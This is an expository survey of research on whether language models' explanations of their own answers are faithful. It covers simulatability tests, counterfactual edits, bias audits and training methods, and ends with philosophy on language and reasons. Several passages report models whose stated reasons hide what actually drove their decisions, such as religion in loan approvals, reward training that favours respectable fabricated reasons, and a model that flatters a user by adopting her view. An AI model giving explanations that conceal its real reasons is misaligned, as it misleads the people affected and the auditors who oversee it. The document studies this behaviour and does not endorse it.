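If a language model's explanation cites a patient's age as the reason she probably has heart disease, a doctor will expect a different answer about a younger patient with the same symptoms. Mayne and colleagues based a test of faithfulness on this expectation. In their example, two patients differ only in age. Someone who has read an explanation that mentions age has a good chance of guessing the model's answer about the second patient, while someone who has read only about chest pain, which both patients have, will probably guess wrong.

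The *simulatability* of an explanation is how much it helps an observer predict the system's answers to related questions. Unlike NeuroFaith's score, a test of simulatability can penalise omissions, because an observer can't take into account a factor the explanation leaves out. The test also doesn't need planted hints, which Mayne and colleagues expect newer models to ignore increasingly often.

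### Seven thousand pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model had to choose between two answers and explain its choice. The questions came from seven datasets. Some were about whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes, some were about whether an employee was likely to leave soon, and some were dilemmas about self-driving cars whose brakes had failed.

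The researchers then gave a second model, the predictor, the question, the first model's answer and a similar question. It predicted how the first model would answer the similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. To check the predictions, the researchers asked the first model the similar question. They did this for 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged the results of five predictors.

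For six of the datasets, Mayne and colleagues chose pairs of existing records that differed in at most two features. Changing one feature to make up the second record can produce an impossible person, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause at 40 or later. The records also have to be similar, because an explanation isn't at fault if it doesn't help predict the answer to a very different question. In an example they take from earlier research, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation is that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. This doesn't help anyone predict how the model would answer if asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill.

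Let $A_0$ be the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it. The simulatability gain is $A_1 - A_0$. A predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

They call this the normalized simulatability gain. Suppose a predictor gets 140 of 200 pairs right without the explanations and 155 right with them. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 77.5%. Dividing that 7.5-point gain by the 30% error rate without explanations gives a normalized gain of 25%, which means the explanations removed, on balance, a quarter of the predictor's mistakes. A negative number would mean the predictor did better without them.

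### How much the explanations helped

For all 18 models, explanations made the predictions more accurate. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and the normalized gain from 11.0% to 36.5%. With GPT-5.2's explanations, for example, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalized gain of 34.7%.

The smallest Qwen model had the lowest normalized gain, and the gain rose with each increase in size within that family, up to 35.6%. Size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8%. Longer reasoning helped Sonnet slightly but didn't help GPT-5.2. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, but that size stops mattering above a fairly modest level of ability.

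These scores measure how well the explanations describe the model, not how well the model understands patients. Qwen3-32B averaged only 55% accuracy across the six datasets that have correct answers. A faithful explanation of a wrong diagnosis still helps the predictor expect the model's next wrong diagnosis.

No explanation could have brought the normalized gain to 100%, since models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions repeatedly and calculated that a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would achieve a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35%, so inconsistency explains only a minor part of the shortfall.

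When the first model gave the same answer to both questions, the predictors wrongly expected a change between 17% and 39% of the time without the explanation, and between 12% and 20% of the time with it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a general impression that the model will stick to its answer. The two predictors that were best without explanations, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained only about 5 points from them, while the other three gained 11 or 12. The gap remained after normalizing, at about 23% against about 34%. An observer who already knows what to expect from a model would probably learn less from its explanations than the headline figures suggest.

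Some explanations misled the predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors get the second answer wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, with most leading models between 6% and 9%. GPT-5.2's appeal to a principle of not taking active measures was one such case. But the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so some of these explanations may only have failed to correct a mistake.

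The normalized gain varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% on the diabetes questions and 6.0% on the driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made the predictions worse. A low score on the dilemmas may not always mean that an explanation is unfaithful. In one dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to pick one. That may be true, but it would not help a predictor.

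Mayne and colleagues also compared the Qwen models' explanations with their chains of thought. Predictors did better with the explanations, even though these averaged 135 words and the chains of thought averaged 722. The researchers suggest that the explanations focus on the important features, while the relevant parts of a long chain of thought are harder to find.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

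An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers even if the model has no special information about itself. Any sensible account of heart disease will mention age, which may remind the observer to consider it. Nisbett and Bellows' observers did something similar using only general knowledge.

To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families. The difference was largest for GPT-5, whose own explanations gave a normalized gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for the replacements. It was smallest for Gemma 3, where the gains were 35.0% and 33.2%.

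In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2 emphasised that she had joined only recently, while Sonnet cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed about the second record, which described someone with more education who had been at the company longer. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's answer on this record when they had read that model's own explanation, but were wrong when they had read the other model's.

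Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. If so, that access explains only a small part of the benefit, because the borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the normalized gain. The difference could also have other causes.

A reasoning model can reread its own chain of thought when it writes its explanation, while a model from another family has no access to it. This difference can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma models don't write such chains and still showed a small one, as did GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off.

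Whether the answer or the explanation comes first may also matter. Mayne and colleagues randomized the order. When the explanation came first, it was part of the model's input as it chose the answer, so the two could match without introspection. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly warn that asking for an explanation may influence the decision.

The most difficult alternative to rule out is that a model has consistent habits. A model that gives a lot of weight to an employee's length of service will probably do so both when it predicts whether she will leave and when it works out a justification from scratch. Its explanation would then fit its later answers better than another model's explanation would, even though it never used the state that produced the first answer. The other model was also at a disadvantage, because it had explained its own answer and hadn't studied the first model's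 behaviour. Another model that had seen a hundred of the first model's answers might have done just as well.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that self-explanations contain information specific to the model, but weaker evidence of introspection. A doctor who only wants to predict the model's next answer can use that information whether or not it came from introspection.

### Asking for the smallest change

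Researchers can ask the model to predict its own answers instead of asking someone else. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes a test in which a model judges a résumé and then edits it to reverse its own recommendation. The model judges the edited résumé in a separate session. If the recommendation changes, the edit counts as a faithful explanation. The results depended on the model, the type of explanation and the task.

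Such an edit is most informative when it is the smallest one that changes the answer. Suppose a model answers that a 58-year-old woman has heart disease, but would answer that she doesn't if she were under 50. An explanation that the answer would change if she were 20 is true but not very useful, and one that gives 57 as young enough is false. The most useful age to give is 49, the oldest at which the answer changes.

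Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that models usually make one of two mistakes when editing an input to change their own answer. When asked for any edit that would change the answer, the models typically made one that worked but was far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such edit, they typically changed too little and the answer stayed the same. The researchers also found that the models didn't try to predict their own answers unless told to, and that telling them to didn't significantly help.

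This is consistent with the positive results on simulatability. An explanation can often help a predictor just by identifying the features that matter. Those questions gave patients' ages in bands, such as "between 40 and 50", so an explanation could be useful without specifying the exact age at which the answer would change.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) seems harder to reconcile with these failures. It tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or judged how one sentence related logically to another. Each model then made a minimal edit to the text that should change its own answer, and classified the edited version. Larger models' edits changed the answer much more often, and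 each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Most edited texts stayed close to the originals.

Both findings can hold because the studies use different standards for a small edit. Kalyvas and colleagues measure how much of the original text survives, and state that they don't claim to have found the smallest possible change. If a model changes "a wonderful film" to "an awful film", most of the review survives, so the edit counts as close. But "a passable film" might have been enough, and a model that can't predict this can't identify the point where its answer changes. A success rate that rises with model size doesn't show that the largest models have found that point.

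Editing the film reviews may also require little self-knowledge. Anyone who reads English can turn a positive review into a negative one, and nearly any classifier will then change its answer. It would help to compare each model's edits with another model's, as Mayne and colleagues did with explanations.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the evidence behind their answers before editing it. This made the explanations more plausible, because the edits more closely matched the passages that people had marked as important, but less faithful, because the edits changed the model's answer less often.

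### Whether the stated reasons are enough

A model may name a factor that affected its answer but leave out one that affected it more. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions at the bank BNY. Eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models matched each of 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisers. The models saw 18 details about each client, such as age, financial goals and assets, and had to name the three that most influenced their choice.

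The researchers then tested whether each detail was *necessary* by replacing it with a very different value and counting how often the model chose another adviser. They tested whether it was *sufficient* by keeping it, replacing the other 17 details with "UNKNOWN", and counting how often the model chose the same adviser.

By both measures, necessity and sufficiency, at least one unnamed detail scored higher than the weakest of the three named ones in about 58% of recommendations. This figure overstates the problem, because the test compares the best of 15 unnamed details with the worst of three named ones, and each score comes from only three runs. A model could correctly name the two most important details and still fail. In another task, the models rated the risk in user messages that each contained only three or four kinds of risk. With less to overlook, the figures fell to 26% for necessity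 and 9% for sufficiency.

Longer reasoning reduced omissions, as measured by sufficiency. GPT-5.4 left out a stronger detail in 76% of its adviser recommendations with reasoning off and in 40% at the highest reasoning setting. But it didn't get steadily better at ranking the three details by importance.

The two measures often disagreed about which details mattered most. This can happen when either of two details about a client is sufficient to lead to the same adviser. Neither is then necessary, because changing one leaves the other in place. The Tiffany storefront in Columbus could have been such a detail.

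*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) extends the idea of sufficiency to explanations in ordinary prose. One of its examples is a fraud alert that cites a large payment made far from the cardholder's home. Many harmless payments also fit this description, such as a hotel bill at the end of a holiday. If the model would let the hotel bill through, the explanation must have left out something that made the first payment suspicious.

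In one method, the model reads its explanation and writes other inputs that would fit it. The model then answers these inputs, and the researchers compare the answers with the original one. The explanation is sufficient if the new answers follow the same pattern as the original.

Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which other inputs one considers. The fraud explanation may be sufficient for customers who never travel and insufficient for those who do. Nguyen and colleagues prove that sufficiency can vary in this way whenever the inputs that fit an explanation don't all produce the same output. They let the model choose the inputs because this should favour its explanation. They still found that explanations were generally insufficient, and that larger or more accurate models did little better.

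This is a demanding standard, because an explanation can be informative without containing enough to reproduce the answer. People also leave out whatever they expect the listener to take for granted. Someone who says she took an umbrella because it was raining doesn't add that she was going outside. The results on simulatability also fit with the standard being demanding, since even the best explanations left about two-thirds of the predictors' mistakes uncorrected.

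### Supplying the missing fact

When a model rejects an option for lacking something, a tester can add what was missing and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with quiz questions. The "candidates" were possible answers, such as films or people, each with a short profile.

One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B chose one of the six films on offer and said that it had ruled out another, *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying that the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. When Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead, the model kept its original choice. (The added date was false, but the model had complained only that a date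 was missing.)

Most cases were less clear. The most favourable run used three small models and about 380 usable questions. In 25 cases, the model switched to the rejected option when given the missing fact but not when given the irrelevant sentence. The reverse happened in 7 cases. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it affects only a small share of the questions. After Rastogi corrected for the number of tests, the same comparison was not statistically significant with a second group of models, or with six options instead of four.

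The strongest result, which was unrelated to the model's stated reason, came from the run with six options. When Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence to one option, the model switched to that option more often if it was the one the model had rejected (36 cases) than if it was one the model hadn't mentioned (9 cases). Perhaps the rejected option was already the runner-up, so a small change was enough to put it first.

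An unchanged choice doesn't prove the reason false either. An employer may reject an applicant for having no degree and still prefer someone else after she gets one. If the choice changes, the model has made a new decision from a new text. Rastogi therefore says it remains unknown whether the stated reason caused the original rejection. However, the original profiles are enough to show that nearly a third of the specific rejections wrongly described a fact as missing.

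The results also depended on how a program read the replies. The first version of the program recorded the option the model had just rejected as its choice in 17% of the replies that Rastogi could check. With that error, six comparisons would have been significant instead of four.

### What models leave out when they screen job applicants

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for reasons that affect models' decisions but are missing from their explanations. They had seven models decide whether to interview job applicants, approve loans and admit students. The hiring task used 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions.

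Earlier studies usually began with a list of suspected biases, but Arcuschin and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 look at 30 applications and suggest what might influence a decision. Another model then wrote two versions of each application, for example one with a woman's name and pronouns and one with a man's. The model under test made a decision on each version and wrote out its reasoning.

Most applications get the same decision in both versions, and these cancel out. Let $n_+$ be the number of applications that succeed only with the feature, $n_-$ the number that succeed only without it, and $N$ the total. The effect of the feature is then

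$$\Delta = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{N}.$$

If 80 of 1,000 applications succeed only with the woman's name and 45 only with the man's, the effect is 3.5 percentage points in favour of women. Arcuschin and colleagues call a feature an "unverbalized bias" if its effect is statistically significant and the model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They use "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or not.

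In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants whose names or other details suggested they were Black, usually by about 3 to 5 points. The reasoning model QwQ-32B also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish. In the loan task, two Gemma models favoured formal writing. The gender and race effects mostly went in the same direction in all three tasks, which makes them more convincing. The individual figures are less certain, since about a third of the effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

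The loan task shows how a model can justify opposite decisions from the same facts. Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, saying the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and approved the other, saying good credit outweighed the same level of debt. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

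Neither explanation looks suspicious by itself, because debt can reasonably count against an applicant and good credit can reasonably outweigh it. Religion determined which factor the model gave more weight, but a reader can see this only by comparing the two explanations.

Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, mentioned such features much more often. For one feature related to race, it did so in 67.5% of its original responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. As a result, it had few unverbalized biases, but Arcuschin and colleagues say the underlying biases were still there. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Their definition counts even this as mentioning the feature, so a model can pass the test by falsely denying that the feature influenced it.

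The search can also miss biases, because it covers only features that o3 suggests. A rewritten application may differ in more than the intended feature, and Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the suggested features for that reason. To check the method, they told a Gemma model to apply certain biases secretly, and the method found 85% of them.

Mayne and colleagues had found no sign that models hide the influence of race or sex. In their questions about income, highly misleading explanations were no more common when race or sex changed than when it stayed the same. In one case, though, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its prediction when race and marital status changed, and its explanation had mentioned neither. The two studies are compatible, because a net bias of three or four decisions in a hundred hardly affects how well an explanation predicts the rest. A rejected applicant can't tell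 from the explanation she receives whether bias affected her own case, but the employer could find out by resubmitting her application with only the name changed.

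## Training models to explain themselves

An employer who finds that a model's explanations leave out race could ask the developer to train it to give better ones. Ordinary training doesn't teach this. A model first learns to continue text that people have written, which is how Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to describe carrying the 1. Developers then commonly have people rate its replies, train a separate reward model to predict those ratings, and adjust the original model until its replies score well. Raters can judge only whether a reason is plausible, and a reward model trained on their ratings has the same limit.

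This second stage can even make explanations less faithful, according to *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025). The reward model scores both the answer and whether the explanation is appropriate, for instance free of bias. If a biased shortcut leads to a high-scoring answer, the chatbot scores highest by using the shortcut and giving a more respectable reason. When Ferreira and colleagues also gave the reward model a measurement of what had caused the answer, misleading explanations became less common, at least in controlled settings.

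For most answers, though, nobody knows what caused the model to give them. Developers also can't write one set of correct explanations and reuse it across models. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that a word that changes one model's answer may make no difference to another's. Researchers have therefore trained models on questions where they planted the cause themselves, found it by changing the question, or estimated it by measuring the model.

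Training can make a model's explanations match its decisions by changing either one. Claude Sonnet 4 justified its loan decisions by citing debt and credit, although the applicant's religion sometimes changed the outcome. A developer could train such a model to include religion in its explanations, which would make it better at reporting what influenced its decisions. Training could instead stop religion from affecting the decisions, which would make the explanation about debt and credit true. A test that checks only whether explanations match decisions can give the same score in both cases.

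### Hidden weights for choosing a flat

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted the causes. They had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, make decisions for 100 characters, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth was buying a flat and Thor was buying a refrigerator. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100. If $o_i$ is an option's value on attribute $i$, rescaled to a common range, the character always chose the option with the higher score:

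$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i.$$

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which attributes run from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest).

| Attribute | Hidden weight | Flat A | Flat B | Weight inferred from choices | Weight reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −40 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −30 | 60 |
| Ceiling height | 70 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 60 | 40 |
| Natural light | 90 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 80 | 70 |
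| Quiet | 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 50 |
| Walkability | −60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −50 | 10 |

Flat A scores −36 + 21 + 36 + 8 − 30 = −1 and flat B scores 61, so this Macbeth buys flat B. The model trains on 50 such choices for each character. It sees the measurements of both flats and the character's choice, but never the weights.

To find out what the model learned, the researchers then give it 50 new pairs of flats and use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to infer the weights that best account for its choices. Across all characters, the inferred weights correlated with the hidden ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

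Next, in a separate conversation, the model sees two flats and must report how heavily it weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without stating its choice. The researchers do this ten times and average the replies. Because the model never sees its earlier choices, it can't work out the weights from them.

Finally, they compare the reported weights $v_i$ with the weights the model actually used, $u_i$. They use the ordinary correlation, where a bar marks an average:

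$$r = \frac{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)(v_i-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^2}}.$$

In the example, the averages are 16 and 46, and $r$ is 0.59. The report is roughly right about light and ceilings, but it wrongly says that Macbeth wants a large flat, as most buyers would. The correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model that halved every reported weight would get the same score.

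Plunkett and colleagues calculated this correlation over all 500 weights and got 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had not been trained on the characters' choices, scored 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people want can't explain the result. They then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best published figure for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

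This looks like more accurate reporting. The second round of training contained no choices and no information about the characters in the test, so it is unlikely to have shifted the models' choices towards their reports. But the models could report more accurately without introspecting. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that learning Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe them, much as someone who has learned that Macbeth likes light can both choose for him and say that he likes light.

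The gain carried over to choices by 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models, such as Jean Valjean's choice of breakfast cereal. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. These figures are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the weights weren't random and an outsider could guess some of them. Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices between options with listed attributes.

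### Rewarding a mention of what mattered

Cheah and colleagues identified what caused a model's answers by changing the question. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. If the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model may answer that Jordan is taking credit rather than being helpful. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The researchers balanced the questions so that half of the insertions changed the answer, so a model that always mentions the insertion earns the reward only half the time.

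The score is the correlation between whether an insertion mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that mentions 80 of 100 insertions that mattered and 20 of 100 that didn't would score 0.6. When the insertion was somebody's opinion about the answer, training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.04 to 0.66 and Qwen3 8B's from 0.06 to 0.61. When it was a single word such as "secretly", Llama's score rose from 0.05 to 0.54 and Qwen's from 0.21 to 0.40.

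On two datasets that the models hadn't trained on, the scores for opinions were 0.25 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the scores for single words stayed below 0.1. Skill with one kind of insertion hardly helped with the other. The best case was Llama, which reached 0.18 on single words after training on opinions. (The paper's text describes this result the other way round, but its table gives 0.06 for that direction.)

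The reward is also crude, because it counts any mention of the inserted word. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the inserted word is "tutorially". A trained model answered that Remy would want to make sure the directions were accurate, then explained that Remy wouldn't worry about whether they were accurate or organized in a "tutorially" fashion. The explanation contradicts the model's answer, but it earned the full reward.

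It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better reporting. Cheah and colleagues trained the models only on their explanations, but the same parameters produce the decisions. Before this training, they labelled which insertions mattered, and they didn't update those labels afterwards. They concede that the decisions may have drifted towards the labels during training, and that they didn't measure this.

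Mentioning a hint is more useful if the reader can tell from the mention what the model would have answered without the hint. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) therefore rewarded simulatability, an objective that Mayne and colleagues also proposed. The model answers a question that contains a hint, and a second model reads its chain of thought and predicts its answer to the question without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the first model rewrites the chain to admit the hint's influence, up to ten times, until the prediction is right. Training then makes chains that led to right predictions more likely and the others less likely.

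On one set of logic questions, the observer had detected only 12% of the cases in which a hint changed the answer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. After training it detected 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. Hase and Potts combine the two kinds of success in one score,

$$G = \sqrt{\text{detection rate} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})},$$

which rose by 31 to 48 points out of 100 across four datasets. Instructions were less effective. Telling Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked raised its score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

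The skill carried over to new hints and new subjects. A smaller OpenAI model trained on general exam questions improved by 47 points on medical ones. But the skill didn't carry over to hints *against* an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Even when Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on such hints, its score on new questions rose only from 53 to 57.

In one case, training made gpt-oss-120b more open about flattering a user but did not stop it from doing so. A woman asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her because the offence was minor. After training, it first argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before.

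Even here, training may have changed more than the model's report. The sentence about adjusting its response comes before the answer and can now help cause it. Too much extra reward for chains of thought that revealed a hint's influence could also make the model follow hints more often, since it can only reveal an influence that exists. Hase and Potts chose an amount that kept the rate of following hints roughly steady.

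They also trained models on ordinary related questions, for example with "most" changed to "least". The observer's accuracy rose by at most about two points. On two of the four datasets, it rose in the same way for an observer who saw only the model's answers and not its reasoning, so the answers had become easier to predict without the explanations becoming more informative. Training with hints didn't help with these questions either. This limits the value of the larger gains, because Mayne and colleagues report that recent models rarely follow such hints and that Anthropic has stopped using them to test Claude.

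### Measuring the model's answers and internal states

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, estimated what caused a model's answers without planting a hint. They calculated how much each word of a question contributed to the model's answer and to its explanation. They ranked the words both ways and scored the explanation by the correlation between the two rankings. For a question about sailing with the answer "windy", an explanation that described wind filling the sails scored 0.25, while one that focused on calm seas scored 0.08. The model wrote five explanations for each answer, and the researchers trained it to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. Training on the highest-scoring explanations alone made the rankings match less closely.

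To test whether training had changed the model's explanations or its decisions, Admoni and colleagues had the trained model explain the original model's answers. On common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 8B originally averaged 0.182. The trained version averaged 0.202 when it explained the original's answers and 0.206 when it explained its own, so most of the gain came from better explanations. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the corresponding averages were 0.225, 0.227 and 0.247. Nearly all of its gain appeared only when the trained model also made the decisions, which suggests that training had changed which words its answers relied on. Accuracy barely changed for either model.

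The gains carried over to other sets of questions, most reliably when the trained model also made the decisions, but largely did not carry over to a different method of measuring a word's importance. Two of the methods agreed on the best of five explanations only about a fifth of the time, no better than chance, so it is doubtful that these scores measure a single property that could be called faithfulness. The scores also compare what influenced the writing of an explanation, not what it claims, and an explanation can depend on the word "sails" without stating that sails mattered.

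Human ratings of plausibility would not have revealed any of this. Three people rated 80 explanations, and the average scores were 2.92 out of 3 before training and 2.88 after it.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) froze one copy of a model and trained another copy to answer questions about it. In one task, while the frozen copy completed "Paris is the capital of", they replaced part of its internal state with the matching part from a sentence about Rome. The trained copy received the replacement state as an input and had to predict whether the frozen copy's answer would change, and to what. In another task, it had to predict the effect of removing a hint such as "Hint: A".

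A trained copy of Qwen3 8B got the hint task exactly right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for a Llama model with the same training and 9% for an untrained Qwen. The untrained model predicted a change in fewer than one case in ten, although the answer changed in about half. On the internal replacements, the trained Qwen scored 64%, the Llama model 54% and the untrained Qwen 5%.

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings. But the closely related Llama 3 8B did just as well as Llama 3.1 8B's own copy at describing what activates an internal feature of Llama 3.1 8B. A much larger Llama and Qwen did worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from having internal states similar to those of the model being explained, which a close relative also has.

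The model that made the decisions never changed, so only the explanations can have improved. However, the trained copy describes the frozen model rather than itself, so a developer would have to run one to decide and the other to explain. The skill extended to new features and to other kinds of internal activity, but the researchers trained a separate explainer for each type of question.

### Changing the decision to fit the explanation

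Researchers could also keep a model's explanation fixed and train its behaviour to match, as Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of asking a model how it handles requests that involve discrimination. If it says it refuses them, it should refuse one in a separate conversation. If it complies, its description and behaviour disagree, but this alone doesn't show which should change.

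Changing a model's behaviour to match its description also makes the description faithful, just as someone who claims to be vegetarian but eats bacon can make the claim true by giving it up.

A future loan applicant would probably prefer this outcome, because a model that bases its decision on her debt and ignores her religion treats her better than one that counts her religion against her and discloses it. Li and colleagues point out that a model's explanation may be a good standard for its behaviour even when it describes that behaviour inaccurately. They suggest using such explanations to improve behaviour without needing many human ratings.

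But an applicant whom the old model has already rejected needs to know why *that* model turned her down. She can't learn that from the new model's account of its own decisions, even if that account is true. An auditor investigating past decisions has the same problem.

The stated reason may also be worse than the real one. Suppose a model recognizes a disease from many faint patterns in a scan but cites one textbook sign. If training makes it rely on that sign alone, its explanations become accurate, but it misdiagnoses more patients. An explanation can be faithful even when the reason is bad, as when a model always adopts the user's opinion and admits it.

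A developer can tell which change has happened by keeping the original model and running the same counterfactual tests on both versions. Comparing their answers on the original applications isn't enough, because two models can give the same answer about an applicant for different reasons.

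## Why explaining might require language

MYCIN, the shoppers and the chatbots all gave their reasons in words. Durrieu and colleagues' program for sorting street photographs couldn't give any, because it could output only a country. It may have had reasons that it couldn't express, but several philosophers and psychologists would say that a system without language has no reasons, or only simple ones.

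### Stating an explanation and forming one

A mechanic hears a rattle under a car, suspects a loose bracket on the exhaust, tightens it, and the rattle stops. She has *formed* an explanation, and she can *state* it if the owner asks what was wrong. She can also learn a card game or plan a wedding, and this ability to handle many kinds of unfamiliar problems is roughly what people mean by general intelligence.

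"Explaining requires language" could be a claim about any of these abilities. If stating an explanation means putting it into words, it obviously takes language, though she could also convey it by pointing to the bracket and shaking it. Whether she needed language to work out what was wrong is much more controversial. Even if she did, to conclude that general intelligence requires language, we would also have to assume that a generally intelligent being has to form explanations.

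Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, reject the idea that people think in language, but they point out that versions of the idea differ in four ways. The first is scope. Some versions cover all propositional thought, meaning any thought that could be true or false, such as the thought that the bracket is loose. Others cover only certain kinds, such as mathematical reasoning. The second is whether language is necessary for the thinking or only makes it faster or more accurate. The third is whether the features of language that matter are shared by all languages, such as words and grammar, or peculiar to one, such as a word for a particular concept. The fourth is whether language matters only while a mind develops or throughout life.

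The strongest version of the claim that thought depends on language is that without words and grammar, nobody at any age can think that a bracket is loose. A very weak version is that a child who learns the Norwegian word *døgn*, which means a day and a night together, finds some sums about time slightly easier. Evidence against the strong version doesn't necessarily count against the weak one.

Fedorenko and colleagues note that the strongest versions of the claim that thinking requires language are the easiest to refute, while narrower ones can be tested only if their supporters specify which kinds of thinking they mean. If a kind of thinking requires language, it should be impossible without language and should always activate the language network, the brain areas that respond to words and sentences. Testing this for explaining requires a task that a creature can do only by forming an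 explanation, and the philosophical arguments rarely describe one.

### The idea of being wrong

The philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, defended one of the strongest versions. Applied to reasons, his argument goes like this:

1. A creature that has reasons has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the idea of a belief, as something that can be true or false.
3. Only a creature that communicates in language can have that idea.

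Therefore, only creatures with language have reasons.

Davidson's premise is that believing something requires an idea of belief. This may seem odd, since a dog apparently believes that a cat is up a tree without having any views about beliefs. Davidson supports the premise with an example of surprise. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, and finds the pocket empty. He could be startled without further thought, but to be *surprised* he must notice that what he now believes differs from what he believed before, and so think that he was wrong. Davidson holds that nobody can have a stock of beliefs unless they can be surprised in this way.

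Davidson supports the link with language by an analogy. A person bolted to the ground can tell which direction an object is in, but often not how far away it is. Someone who can move can work out the distance by looking from another position. Davidson thinks two people talking about an object are like two such positions. Because each can judge the object differently, they get the idea of how it really is, whatever either of them believes. He admits he can't prove that this is the only way to get this idea. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads him as a radical sceptic about whether creatures without language think, which is a milder position than denying that they do.

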